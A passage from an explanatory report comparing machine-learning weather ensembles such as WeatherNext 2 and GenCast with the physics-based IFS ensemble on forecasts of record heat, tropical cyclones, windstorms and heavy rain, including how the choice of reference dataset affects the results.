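| WeatherNext 2 | 25% | 23% | 24% |
| GenCast | 17% | 16% | 21% |
| Corrected IFS ensemble | 14% | 11% | 14% |

WeatherNext 2's advantage was about the same on records as on ordinary days, while GenCast's was larger on records. The threshold-weighted CRPS gave similar figures. Both models' advantages shrank with lead time; for the hottest 1% of temperatures, they fell from about 30% at 12 hours to 14–18% at five days.

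The lead also varied by region. WeatherNext 2 improved on the IFS ensemble's record forecasts by more than 30% in Asia, but by only 9–12% in Australia and the southern mid-latitudes, where GenCast improved on the IFS ensemble by just 1–2%. Since a few heatwaves can decide a region's result for one year, these differences may not hold in other years.

### Records above every ensemble member

An ensemble misses a heat record completely when the temperature is higher than any of its members forecast. The IFS ensemble missed 39–45% of heat records this way, depending on lead time, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for GenCast.

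Even a perfect ensemble would miss some records. If the true chance of breaking a record were 10%, only five of 50 members would exceed the old record on average. When the record was broken, the real temperature would be higher than all 50 members about 20% of the time, or all 64 members of a larger ensemble about 15% of the time. WeatherNext 2's larger ensemble therefore explains only a small part of its advantage over the IFS ensemble.

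One example is the heatwave of July 2022, when the United Kingdom passed 40 °C for the first time. In London on 19 July, the temperature was higher than any member of the IFS ensemble had forecast 36 or 12 hours ahead, while GenCast still gave substantial probability to temperatures near the one that occurred. In Brussels, the machine-learning forecasts were too hot at first but lost this error closer to the day, while the IFS ensemble was too cool at every lead time shown.

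Wessel and colleagues also compared HRES with the IFS ensemble on the records. HRES was warmer than the ensemble mean in more than 80% of cases, so its error was much smaller. They attribute this to HRES being a single forecast, and argue that it explains some of HRES's success in the April study. But a randomly chosen ensemble member would be warmer than the mean only about half the time. Something else must have made HRES warmer on these days, perhaps its finer grid.

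### Do the probabilities match how often records fall?

A forecast is calibrated in the tail if records are broken as often as its probabilities imply, and by the margins they imply. Three days ahead, the IFS ensemble's probabilities added up to only about 68 heat records for every 100 that occurred, compared with 103 for WeatherNext 2 and about 105 for GenCast. WeatherNext 2 and GenCast also gave reliable probabilities for how far temperatures exceeded the old records.

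The statistical correction of the IFS ensemble replaces its members with a bell curve. If m is the ensemble's mean and s² its variance, the curve has

mean = a + b·m + a seasonal term, and variance = γ + δ·s².

Wessel and colleagues estimated the constants for each grid cell and lead time from forecasts of 2018 and 2019. If the forecasts for a valley were usually a degree too cool and too close together, the correction would shift the curve toward warmer temperatures and widen it.

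Only 9–16% of records exceeded every member of the corrected ensemble, as few as for WeatherNext 2, and its mean error on the records was also similar to WeatherNext 2's. However, its probabilities added up to 139 records for every 100 that occurred, so it caught some records by forecasting too many. On the Brier score, which penalizes this, WeatherNext 2's error for records was about 12% lower than the corrected ensemble's (0.76 versus 0.86), and GenCast's was about 8% lower.

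As with the average scores, these two figures are fairer estimates of the models' advantage than the 24% and 21% measured against the raw ensemble. Weather services use more elaborate corrections than this one and could also apply them to machine-learning forecasts.

### Beyond the old record

Van Velthoven and colleagues wanted to know whether the advantage lasts when an event goes far beyond the old record. For each place and month, they set a series of thresholds

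u(k) = r + k·s,

where r is the ERA5 record for 1979–2021 and s is the standard deviation of that month's highest temperature from one year to the next. If the record is 40 degrees and s is 1.5 degrees, the threshold for k = 2 is 43 degrees. For cold, the thresholds go down from the record instead of up.

They compared four ensemble models (WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini) with the IFS ensemble on a 1.5-degree grid, at lead times of two, five, seven and ten days. ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast have public code and run at this coarse resolution. GenCast-mini is a small version of GenCast, and its results do not carry over to the full model. They used ERA5 as the main reference.

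For heat, the machine-learning models' lead over the IFS ensemble grew with the threshold's distance from the old record. Two days ahead, their threshold-weighted CRPS was 18–34% better at the old record and 55–62% better at k = 2. Ten days ahead, it was 2–10% better at the old record and 26–46% better at k = 2.

For cold, the models were 34–41% better at the record two days ahead and 20–42% better at k = 2. Only WeatherNext 2's advantage grew with distance from the record.

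The models did less well on wind. ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were 16–19% better than the IFS ensemble at the wind record two days ahead, but GenCast-mini was 29% worse. At ten days and k = 2, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were both about 5% worse than the IFS ensemble, and only ArchesWeatherGen was still better.

A model's average score did not always predict its score on records. In two-day forecasts, ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast were almost 20% worse than the IFS ensemble on wind speeds in general, but better on wind records.

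The next table shows how many cases went beyond each threshold in 2022, out of about 4.8 million for each variable.

| Threshold | Heat | Cold | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old record (k = 0) | 5,129 | 1,665 | 2,971 |
| k = 1 | 610 | 446 | 688 |
| k = 2 | 28 | 203 | 200 |
| k = 2.5 | 4 | 157 | 115 |

The 55–62% lead on heat at k = 2 is therefore based on 28 cases of such heat, which may not be separate events. A heatwave of 1,000 by 1,000 kilometres covers about 36 boxes of this grid near the equator, so all 28 cases could come from the same afternoon.

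Errors in the IFS ensemble also explain some of the growth in the machine-learning models' lead. Two days ahead, the ensemble's probabilities at k = 2 added up to 8.3 times as much extreme heat as occurred, and the score penalizes this heavily. WeatherNext 2 and ArchesWeatherGen forecast about two-thirds as much as occurred, while U-Cast and GenCast-mini forecast more than twice as much. The machine-learning models' lead can therefore grow even if their own probabilities are poor.

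### Where the heat gain comes from

The threshold-weighted CRPS averages over all cases, so the average can be split into cases where a record was broken and cases where none was. Two days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 20.8% better than the IFS ensemble on heat records, and about 99% of that gain came from cases where no record was broken. For the other three models, such cases accounted for 54–58% of the gain.

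For example, take 1,000 days with a single record. A nervous forecaster gives a 20% chance of a record on 50 days, including the day it falls, and 0% on the rest. A selective forecaster gives 20% on only ten days, again including that day. Their Brier penalties add up to 2.6 and 1.0, so the selective forecaster scores 62% better. The whole improvement comes from fewer false alarms, which is valuable to a town that pays for each one, but both forecasters gave the same warning on the day of the record.

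WeatherNext 2 was slightly worse than the IFS ensemble on the records that did occur. Its ordinary CRPS was 3.1% higher at k = 0 and 17.9% higher on the 28 cases at k = 2. GenCast-mini was 20.3% worse on those 28 cases, although its threshold-weighted CRPS over all cases was 55% better.

Because of the forecaster's dilemma, this comparison favours an ensemble that forecasts extreme heat too often, as the IFS ensemble did at k = 2. The result therefore doesn't show that WeatherNext 2 had less information about those heatwaves, and the 61% gain in its overall score at k = 2 doesn't show that it forecast them better.

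The evidence in favour of machine learning is clearer for cold records. At k = 2, all four models had a lower threshold-weighted CRPS than the IFS ensemble on the cold extremes that occurred. WeatherNext 2 scored 0.38 degrees, compared with 0.74 for the IFS ensemble, and its penalties on the other days were only slightly larger.

### Two reference datasets, different records

All these results depend on which dataset counts as the truth. Wessel and colleagues found 622,799 cases of record heat in ERA5 in 2022 and 795,818 in the HRES analysis, but only 317,268 were in both. About half of the ERA5 records and 60% of the HRES-analysis records were missing from the other dataset, though many of these had a counterpart there on a similar day or in a nearby cell. The two datasets agreed more on milder extremes. Among the hottest 10% of temperatures, 65% of the ERA5 cases were also in the HRES analysis.

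One reason is that the HRES analysis has a grid spacing of about 9 kilometres and ERA5 about 31, so they represent mountains and coasts differently. ECMWF also produced the 2022 HRES analysis with a newer version of its forecasting system and more observations.

The old records come from ERA5 in both cases, because the HRES analysis has no comparable archive going back to 1979. A steady difference between the datasets therefore changes how easily the HRES analysis breaks a record. If it is always 0.5 degrees warmer than ERA5 in some cell and the ERA5 record is 30 degrees, it breaks the record whenever ERA5 passes 29.5. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that the HRES analysis set heat records almost every month over the tropical Atlantic, where ERA5 set few. Over tropical land, the HRES analysis tended to be cooler than ERA5, and the March 2022 heatwave in India and Pakistan was clear in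 ERA5 but weak in the HRES analysis.

The two papers disagree about which dataset has more heat records over land. Wessel and colleagues counted 28% more in the HRES analysis than in ERA5, and Van Velthoven and colleagues counted 31% fewer. Their different grids may be the main reason, because many of the extra records in the HRES analysis lie along mountains and coasts, and averaging onto a 1.5-degree grid would remove much of that local detail. The papers also used different baseline years and definitions of a record.

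### Which rankings reverse

In their rerun of the April comparison for 2020, Van Velthoven and colleagues isolated the effect of the reference data. They kept the forecasts and the ERA5 heat and wind records the same and changed only the dataset they measured errors against. The table gives the RMSE of forecasts made two days ahead, in degrees for heat and metres per second for wind.

| Model | Heat, against ERA5 | Heat, against the HRES analysis | Wind, against ERA5 | Wind, against the HRES analysis |
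|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

On heat records, HRES goes from worst to best when the reference dataset changes. Scoring each model against its own reference, as the April study did in its main test, would compare HRES's 0.87 with GraphCast's 1.42. Cold records show the same reversal. On wind records, HRES has the smallest error against either dataset, so the April study's finding on wind is more robust than its finding on temperature.

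The reversal on heat also appeared in cases where GraphCast and HRES both forecast a record, whether or not one was set, so it does not come only from selecting cases by outcome. GraphCast had the smaller error against ERA5 (1.07 degrees, versus 1.31 for HRES), and HRES had the smaller error against its own analysis (0.90 degrees, versus 1.09 for GraphCast).

The ensemble models behave similarly. Each tends to do best against the dataset that supplied its starting maps and its final training data.

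| Models | Started from and last trained on | Heat records, against the HRES analysis | Heat records, against ERA5 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 and operational GenCast, 2022 | HRES analysis | Clearly better than the IFS ensemble | Mixed | Wessel and colleagues |
| Original GenCast, 2020 | ERA5 | Worst of the models tested | Clearly better than the IFS ensemble | Wessel and colleagues |
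| ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini, 2022 | ERA5 | Mostly worse at the old record, mostly better far beyond it | Better than the IFS ensemble | Van Velthoven and colleagues |

Against ERA5, WeatherNext 2 and operational GenCast still had better Brier scores than the IFS ensemble on records at noon UTC, which is daytime over most land, but worse scores at midnight UTC. Most of the machine-learning models' losses came from records that appear only in the HRES analysis. They gave these records much higher probabilities than the IFS ensemble did, which counts as success against the HRES analysis but as false alarms against ERA5.

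Biegert and colleagues warn in their October paper that scoring machine-learning models against the dataset they were trained on favours them, because physics-based models aren't designed to reproduce that particular estimate of the weather. For the corrected IFS ensemble, the effect was large enough to erase a 14% gain in average CRPS when Wessel and colleagues fitted the correction to the HRES analysis and scored it against ERA5. When they fitted the correction to ERA5 instead, the ensemble beat both WeatherNext 2 and operational GenCast on that measure. Some of the skill in the first table therefore comes from matching the ways the HRES analysis differs from other estimates, especially in the mountains.

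In their June paper, Biegert and colleagues found little change when they switched from ERA5 to ECMWF's operational analysis. Their cell-by-cell recalibration should remove steady local differences between the datasets. For the operational analysis, they also used versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather that start from that analysis. The small change supports the view that many of the reversals reflect local offsets rather than differences in how well the models predict heat.

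### What weather stations show

To decide which reference data to trust, Wessel and colleagues compared the forecasts with thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations. They defined each station's records from its own readings for 1979–2017. For each station, they used the forecast for the nearest land cell, and they excluded stations more than 30 kilometres from that cell.

WeatherNext 2 and operational GenCast again beat the IFS ensemble on records. At 72 hours, their Brier scores were 10% and 7% better, respectively, less than half the gains of 24% and 21% measured against the HRES analysis. At 84 hours, when the forecasts are for noon UTC, the gains were 19% and 16%.

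All the ensembles missed more records at stations than on the grid. Between 50 and 52% of station records exceeded the forecasts of every member of the machine-learning ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the IFS ensemble. This is again partly because a station measures a single point while a forecast value represents a whole grid cell, and the team did not correct the forecasts for each station's surroundings.

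The station readings are the best evidence in either paper that the advantage on record heat is real, because neither model trained directly on them. They are not fully independent, though, since ECMWF feeds them into both ERA5 and the HRES analysis, and the models learned from them indirectly. Stations also cover the globe unevenly, so the evidence is weakest for places with few of them.

Wessel and colleagues add a statistical check that estimates how often the two datasets disagree about a record and adjusts the Brier score accordingly. The adjusted score favours the machine-learning models whichever dataset is treated as the truth. This is weaker support than it seems, because if ERA5 is the truth, the forecasts can be scored against it directly, and at 72 hours that direct score put the IFS ensemble ahead on records.

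### How far the two papers agree

Both papers find that machine-learning ensembles can forecast temperature records at least as well as the IFS ensemble, and usually better, when the reference data match the data the models were last trained on. This is evidence against the April study's expectation that ensemble models would struggle with records as the deterministic models did. Neither paper claims that the models can extrapolate without limit, and Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out a limit.

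The two groups differ in how much weight they give the advantage. Wessel and colleagues write that the machine-learning models "clearly outperform" the IFS ensemble, and attribute many of the reported weaknesses to unsuitable comparisons. They regard the HRES analysis as the more reliable reference because it is newer and finer. Van Velthoven and colleagues do not choose between the datasets, and they stress that a model can score well over all days and still give wrong probabilities and show no improvement on the records that are broken.

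For records that were broken, Wessel and colleagues found that WeatherNext 2's mean forecast was closer to the actual temperature than the IFS ensemble's, but Van Velthoven and colleagues found it slightly worse. In Wessel and colleagues' results, errors were 1.4–2.9 degrees for the machine-learning models and 2.8–4.1 degrees for the IFS ensemble. Their main test scored WeatherNext 2 against the HRES analysis on a fine grid, while Van Velthoven and colleagues scored it against ERA5 on a coarse one. WeatherNext 2's final training used the HRES analysis, so the choice of reference probably accounts for much of the difference.

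The two papers are also not fully independent of each other. Both cover the weather of 2022, include WeatherNext 2, and compare it with the IFS ensemble as it ran that year, before ECMWF increased its resolution. Neither has been peer reviewed yet. Wessel and colleagues tested only temperature, which varies smoothly and gives large samples. Van Velthoven and colleagues used a 1.5-degree grid, which cannot show local peaks or gusts. Their wind results, the weakest for machine learning, cover only average speeds near the ground at two times a day.

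## How well do the models forecast cyclones, windstorms and heavy rain?

Machine-learning models now forecast the paths of tropical cyclones better than the leading physics-based models in most tests, but many still underestimate wind speeds. Tropical cyclones are rotating storms, called hurricanes in the Atlantic and typhoons in the western Pacific. A storm's track is the path of its centre, and its intensity is its strongest sustained wind near the surface. Track depends mainly on the large-scale winds that steer the storm, while intensity depends much more on the storm's core, which may be only a few grid boxes wide in a global model.

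### Where the storm goes

In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested ensemble models on 178 tropical cyclones that reached hurricane strength (winds of at least 64 knots, or 33 metres per second). For 125 storms from 2021–2023, they compared the IFS ensemble with GenCast and FourCastNet 3, both trained only on ERA5. For 53 storms from 2025, they compared the IFS ensemble with WeatherNext 2 and the operational GenCast, both trained further on the HRES analysis. Each forecast started 12 hours before the storm's first wind report and ran for 15 days.

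Earlier tests usually measured the distance between the real storm and the average position of the ensemble members. The average can mislead when the members disagree about the route. For Typhoon Bualoi in 2025, the IFS members split into separate clusters, so their average could fall where few members put the storm. Chalumeau and colleagues instead turned the members' positions into a probability map by placing a smooth bump K on each one:

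p(x) = (1/M) Σ K(x − xₘ),

where M is the number of members that contain the storm and xₘ is the position in member m. The score is the average of −log p at the places where the storm went, so lower is better.

| Model | Storms | Location score | Members containing the storm | Better than the IFS ensemble on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenCast | 2021–2023 | 13.31 | 75% | 68% of storms |
| FourCastNet 3 | 2021–2023 | 13.39 | 74% | 58% of storms |
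| IFS ensemble | 2021–2023 | 13.49 | 72% | |
| WeatherNext 2 | 2025 | 12.13 | 79% | about 90% of storms |
| Operational GenCast | 2025 | 12.55 | 78% | 78% of storms |
| IFS ensemble | 2025 | 13.06 | 66% | |

The score is logarithmic, so the gap of 0.93 between WeatherNext 2 and the IFS ensemble means that WeatherNext 2 typically assigned about 2.5 times as much probability density to the storm's actual position. GenCast's advantage in the earlier years was only about 20%.

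The 90% figure covers 41 of the 53 storms from 2025. The team included a storm only if every model had at least ten members containing it at five or more lead times. Members without the storm don't count in the location score, so a model could score well with a few accurate members even if most of its ensemble missed the storm. WeatherNext 2 did not benefit from this, because more of its members contained the storm.

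A high share of ensemble members containing the storm is harder to interpret, because the test included only cyclones that formed and became strong. A model that turned every tropical disturbance into a hurricane would do well on this measure, which is another instance of the forecaster's dilemma. Chalumeau and colleagues acknowledge that judging forecasts of cyclone formation would require cases where no cyclone formed.

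The tracking software, which has to find the storm in each forecast map, can also affect the results. Alet and colleagues found in 2025 that WeatherNext 2's tracks were about as accurate three days ahead as GenCast's were two days ahead. They think part of the gain came from WeatherNext 2's shorter time steps, which cause fewer tracking errors, but a version with 12-hour steps was still more accurate than GenCast from two days ahead onwards.

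*TCBench* (Gomez, McGraw and colleagues, 2026) also scored cyclone forecasts one to five days ahead. Chalumeau and colleagues report that the American physics-based ensemble, GEFS, had a better CRPS for track in that study than the machine-learning ensembles. The two studies used different storms, references and rules for matching forecasts to storms, so it is unclear which of these differences explains the disagreement.

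### How strong the storm becomes

In the 2025 test, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast also forecast wind and pressure fields around cyclones better than the IFS ensemble, with a larger CRPS advantage there than over the whole globe. They also placed the areas of strongest wind and lowest pressure more accurately. To measure placement separately from strength, Chalumeau and colleagues compared where each model forecast its windiest 10% of values, however strong, with where the windiest 10% fell in the HRES analysis.

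WeatherNext 2 and GenCast forecast peak winds that were too weak at short and medium lead times, while the IFS ensemble stayed within 10% of the HRES analysis. Peak wind here means the strongest wind in the region around the storm's real track, taken from each ensemble member and from the analysis. The machine-learning ensembles also had too little spread, and the IFS ensemble had too much.

In the earlier years, GenCast's CRPS around cyclones was 3–5% better than FourCastNet 3's, but its peak winds were further below ERA5's for about the first six days of the forecast. A model can score well around cyclones even when its peak winds are too weak, because the storm's core covers little of the scored region.

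### Why the winds come out too weak

A cyclone's strongest winds form a ring around the eye that is too narrow for a 0.25-degree grid to resolve. If winds are 60 metres per second in the ring, which covers a quarter of a grid box, and 30 in the rest of the box, the box averages 37.5. A forecast that gets this average right is still more than 20 metres per second below the peak.

The training data have the same fault, so some of the error exists before any forecasting begins. *3DTCR* (2026) measured this error by comparing peak winds from several datasets with observed ones. The table gives the RMSE in metres per second.

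| Source of the peak wind | Cases one day ahead | Cases five days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| ERA5 | 18.9 | 21.2 |
| FuXi (machine learning, 0.25 degrees) | 20.2 | 23.9 |
| HRES | 14.0 | 19.1 |
| Physics-based model with a 3 km grid | 11.0 | 12.1 |

A network that reproduced ERA5 perfectly would have a wind speed error of about 19 metres per second, and FuXi's error one day ahead is only slightly larger. Training on the HRES analysis should help because its winds are stronger than ERA5's. But Chalumeau and colleagues found that after further training on the HRES analysis, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast still produced wind strengths closer to ERA5's than to the analysis's. They suggest that the original training on ERA5 still influences the models, although their test cannot establish the cause.

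Training on multi-step forecasts makes deterministic models underestimate cyclone intensity even more. In ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts*, a version of AIFS trained further on multi-step forecasts, as the operational one is, forecast tracks much better but made cyclones far too weak. Another version, trained further on single steps only, kept most of the improvement in tracks. Its intensity forecasts were about as good as those of ECMWF's physics-based model, and better beyond 36 hours. Smoothing a forecast does little harm to the steering winds, which vary over thousands of kilometres, but it weakens the cyclone's core.

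### Do wind and pressure still fit together?

Air spirals faster around a deeper centre of low pressure, so strong winds and low central pressure occur together in real cyclones. WeatherNext 2's training does not directly reward this relationship, because the CRPS scores each variable at each place separately.

Chalumeau and colleagues took the strongest wind and the lowest pressure around the storm from every ensemble member at each forecast time. They ranked the winds and the pressures separately, from lowest to highest, and measured how closely the two rankings matched. Ranking removes the effect of weak winds, because halving every wind speed would leave the order unchanged.

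In 2025 the rank correlation between storms' wind strength and pressure was −0.83 for WeatherNext 2 and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the HRES analysis. A value of −1 would mean that storms with stronger winds always had lower pressure. In 2021–2023, GenCast and FourCastNet 3 both had −0.83, close to the IFS ensemble (−0.84) and ERA5 (−0.86).

The models have therefore learned that wind and pressure vary together, which is evidence that their storms aren't arbitrary patterns. They may still give the wrong wind speed for a given pressure, which matters to people in the storm's path. A model whose winds were always 15 metres per second too low could pass this test perfectly.

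### Training on the storms themselves

To address weak winds in its forecasts, DeepMind built a second model, WeatherNext Cyclones, and trained it on observed storms as well as weather maps. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes the model. WeatherNext Cyclones has the same basic design as WeatherNext 2, but its training data included IBTrACS, a record of almost 5,000 cyclones with expert estimates of each storm's position, peak wind and size, based on the available observations.

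A cyclone record has a few numbers for each storm, but the network works with maps, so the team converted the record into extra maps. One marks the storm's centre with a smooth bump, from which the network learns to locate cyclones. Others give the storm's properties at every grid point in a disc of 120 kilometres around the centre, for example a peak wind of 130 knots. The network learns to predict these maps together with the weather, and a tracking program converts them back into a position and a peak wind. The forecast can therefore include the storm's peak wind, which the average wind over a grid box does not show.

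The team tested the model on storms worldwide in 2023–2024 and on Atlantic and eastern Pacific storms in 2025, each time retraining it on data up to the end of the previous year. Its five-day track forecasts for 2023–2024 were off by an average of 230 kilometres, compared with 335 for GenCast and 370 for the IFS ensemble.

The main benchmark for intensity was HAFS, a high-resolution American hurricane model. Three days ahead, the error of WeatherNext Cyclones was 3.75 knots lower, and its advantage was statistically significant from half a day to 3.25 days. But HAFS gives a single forecast, while the score for WeatherNext Cyclones is for the mean of an ensemble, and averaging lowers the error. The hurricane forecasters' consensus is a fairer comparison because it is also an average, of several intensity models. WeatherNext Cyclones was more accurate than the consensus at short lead times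 and less accurate at long ones. Adding it to the consensus reduced the intensity error by 6% on average, and the track error by 28%. Alet, Andersson and colleagues conclude that physics-based models still contribute substantially to intensity forecasts.

They also tested rapid intensification, when a storm's winds increase by at least 30 knots in 24 hours. Their measure was the critical success index,

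CSI = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms).

The index rose from just below 0.3 for the leading operational models to 0.5, a large improvement. A forecaster who correctly predicted 67 of 100 such events and raised 34 false alarms would score 0.5, so about a third of that forecaster's warnings would still be wrong. The 0.5 also appears to be the score at the most favourable probability threshold, and a forecaster would have to choose the threshold in advance.

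Large ensembles help users who need to act on small risks. If a hurricane would cost an unprepared port 1,000 times as much as preparing, the port should act when the chance of one exceeds 0.1%. The smallest nonzero probability a 50-member ensemble can give is 2%, while a 1,000-member ensemble can give 0.1%. The team found that a 1,000-member forecast seven days ahead was worth more to such a user than a 50-member forecast five days ahead. This measure of value subtracts the cost of false alarms, but the location test on known storms does not.

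Two other groups found that a global forecast contains enough information to correct its own winds. In *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to predict the errors of ECMWF's AIFS from its forecast of the storm and its surroundings. On storms from 2025, the correction reduced the average wind error to about 11 knots, statistically indistinguishable from the error of Google's cyclone model, and the average bias from almost −29 knots to about −2. For rapidly intensifying storms, it reduced the error from about 70 to 23 knots, but all the systems still forecast peaks that were too low for some of these storms.

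*TC-Next* (Wang and Chen, 2026) combines a global forecast with satellite images to forecast cyclone intensity. Wang and Chen trained the model on GraphCast forecasts, then applied it unchanged to WeatherNext Cyclones' weather maps for the western Pacific in 2025. Its average intensity error was lower than that of WeatherNext Cyclones' own tracker from 6 to 24 hours ahead. The weak winds that Chalumeau and colleagues found in WeatherNext 2's output can therefore probably be corrected, at least on average.

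### Official results for 2025

The US National Hurricane Center, which issues official forecasts for the Atlantic and eastern Pacific, checks its own forecasts and the models' after every season. For 2025, *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) included the mean of Google's cyclone ensemble for the first time. The table gives average errors three and five days ahead, with track errors converted to kilometres. The baseline uses only a storm's recent behaviour and what past storms did.

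| Forecast | Track, Atlantic (km) | Track, eastern Pacific (km) | Peak wind, Atlantic (knots) | Peak wind, eastern Pacific (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's model | 123 / 321 | 84 / 162 | 14.6 / 21.9 | 12.9 / 16.7 |
| Official human forecast | 151 / 312 | 97 / 207 | 14.6 / 20.4 | 10.5 / 14.2 |
| HAFS (version A) | 198 / 334 | 158 / 302 | 16.2 / 21.8 | 13.8 / 12.0 |
| ECMWF physics-based forecast | 190 / 323 | 131 / 252 | 29.6 / 35.3 | 20.3 / 26.0 |
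| Baseline | 544 / 794 | 428 / 748 | 31.0 / 37.3 | 19.3 / 24.3 |

Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the research paper, claims that the model gives forecasters an extra day. In these results, the model's three-day track error in the Atlantic was almost the same as ECMWF's two-day error (121 kilometres), a gain of one day. At five days there was no gain over ECMWF. In the eastern Pacific, the model's four-day error (105 kilometres) was close to ECMWF's two-day error (100 kilometres), a gain of nearly two days.

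The results for peak wind are closer. Google's model matched the human forecasters three days ahead in the Atlantic, but in the eastern Pacific the forecasters did better at every lead time, and HAFS was clearly better than Google's model at five days. ECMWF's physics-based forecast hardly beat the baseline in the Atlantic and fell short of it in the eastern Pacific, so a machine-learning model has to do much better than ECMWF's global forecast to be useful for forecasting intensity.

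A machine-learning model that forecasts cyclone tracks well may still forecast intensity poorly. Local 10, a Florida television station, reported in *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) that the AIFS had better tracks than ECMWF's physics-based forecast in the 2025 season but practically no skill on intensity.

The five-day figures come from only 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific. Successive forecasts start six hours apart and often concern the same storm, so the number of independent tests is smaller. The human forecasters could also see the Google forecasts during the season, so the official forecast is not independent of them. Two of the verification report's four authors, Cangialosi and Martinez, also co-wrote DeepMind's paper. This overlap probably matters little for the track errors, which are distances calculated in the same way for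 every model.

The 2026 season is still under way, so no official verification is out yet. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports preliminary figures up to 6 September from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the hurricane centre and another co-author of the DeepMind paper. In these figures, Google's model had the lowest track error of all publicly available models across the Atlantic, eastern Pacific and central Pacific.

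### Windstorms outside the tropics

Europe's winter storms draw their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, and their strongest winds often lie in narrow bands far from the centre. IBTrACS includes these storms only if they began as tropical cyclones, so WeatherNext Cyclones' training on observed storms helps little in forecasting them.

*Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model* (2026) compared the machine-learning model Bris with MEPS, a regional physics-based model, on storm Poly, which hit the Netherlands in July 2023. Bris located the storm's centre about as well as MEPS, and sometimes better, and forecast its depth equally well. But 30 hours ahead, Bris's winds were systematically too weak, while those of MEPS closely resembled the analysis. As the lead time grew, Bris's winds and the pressure differences that drive them weakened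 together, so the forecast stayed physically balanced but showed a weaker storm, much like the forecasts of tropical cyclones.

*Building Machine Learning Limited Area Models* (2025) reports on regional models for Switzerland and Denmark during storm Ciara in February 2020. Three days into the forecast, the Swiss model still reproduced the stronger winds in alpine valleys, but it tended to forecast some of the highest winds too low compared with the physics-based model. Each study covers a single storm, but their results are consistent with Van Velthoven and colleagues' broader finding that machine learning has a smaller advantage on wind records than on temperature records.

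### Heavy rain and snow

The evidence on rain is weaker than on wind. DeepMind's cyclone paper doesn't test rainfall, which it leaves to future work along with storm surge and gusts. The extra day of warning it reports applies to a storm's position, winds and size, but much of the damage from cyclones comes from water.

Rain varies over even shorter distances than wind. If 100 millimetres fall on 25 square kilometres and the rest of a 28-kilometre grid box stays dry, the box average is about 3 millimetres. Networks trained on ERA5 also inherit its weakness on extreme rain. Biegert and colleagues found in June that GraphCast's forecasts had more potential than HRES's on record rain, but that result is for grid-box averages after the forecasts were recalibrated, so it doesn't establish how well either model would warn of a flash flood. The best-known case is the Dubai rainfall of 2024, which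 the next section covers.

In February 2026, a blizzard struck the north-eastern United States and dropped about 20 inches (51 centimetres) of snow on New York's Central Park. In the radio feature *AI and weather forecasts*, the physicist Randy Simon says that the main US physics-based model forecast heavy snow several days ahead, while machine-learning models were less certain. The feature doesn't name the machine-learning models or give their forecast amounts, so it is weak evidence even about this storm. Simon calls the blizzard a gray swan, a plausible event that people assume to be unlikely, but he also says it was only Manhattan's ninth-biggest snowstorm.

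A less certain forecast can also be accurate. A 40% chance of heavy snow is the right forecast if four in ten such storms bring it, and we can't tell whether they do from one storm that people discuss because the snow fell.

The same caution applies to machine learning's successes. Google DeepMind says its model helped the hurricane centre forecast the rapid strengthening of Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025. Slides from NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, put the centre's track error four days before landfall at 20 kilometres (11 nautical miles). The centre's average four-day error in the Atlantic that year was 205 kilometres, so an error that small involves some luck, even for an excellent system.

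Studying a single storm is better for finding out how a forecast goes wrong than for measuring how often a model succeeds, which requires many storms, including ones that were forecast but never arrived. The weakening winds and pressure differences in forecasts of Storm Poly, for example, point to a particular fault, which researchers can then look for in other storms. A single storm can also disprove a claim that a model never forecasts rapid strengthening.

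## Can a model forecast an event unlike any in its training data?

A machine-learning weather model can forecast an event that is new to a place if the model's training data contain similar events from other places. But when researchers removed the strongest tropical cyclones from a model's training data, the retrained model could not forecast storms of that strength.

### Three ways an event can be new

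A local record is more extreme than anything in the training data for that location, but similar weather has occurred elsewhere. An event of new intensity is stronger than any other of its kind anywhere in the data, for example a hurricane with a lower central pressure than any since 1979. A new combination consists of values that each appear in the data, but never together.

Climate scientists call an extreme event a gray swan if it is physically plausible but absent from the historical record. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues divide gray swans into two groups in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (2026). A regional gray swan breaks the local record, but the training data contain events elsewhere that arose from the same processes and were at least as strong. A global gray swan is stronger than any event in the training data that arose from the same processes.

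Tests on record heat, cold and wind, like the one by Zhang and colleagues, mostly use local records. Each month has its own record, so a 33-degree September day can be a record in a city that reaches 38 degrees every July. Many networks use one temperature scale for the whole planet, as Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* If the global average is 5 degrees and the standard deviation is 21, a 41-degree day enters the network as 1.7 standard deviations above average, whether it is a record in Brussels or an ordinary day in Baghdad. The soft cap that Zhang and colleagues found therefore can't simply be the highest temperature in the training data.

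Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, reviewed 73 peer-reviewed papers and concluded that physics-based models still do better on record-breaking events. Only a few of the papers studied such events explicitly, and almost all of those tests used deterministic models.

### Deleting the strongest cyclones

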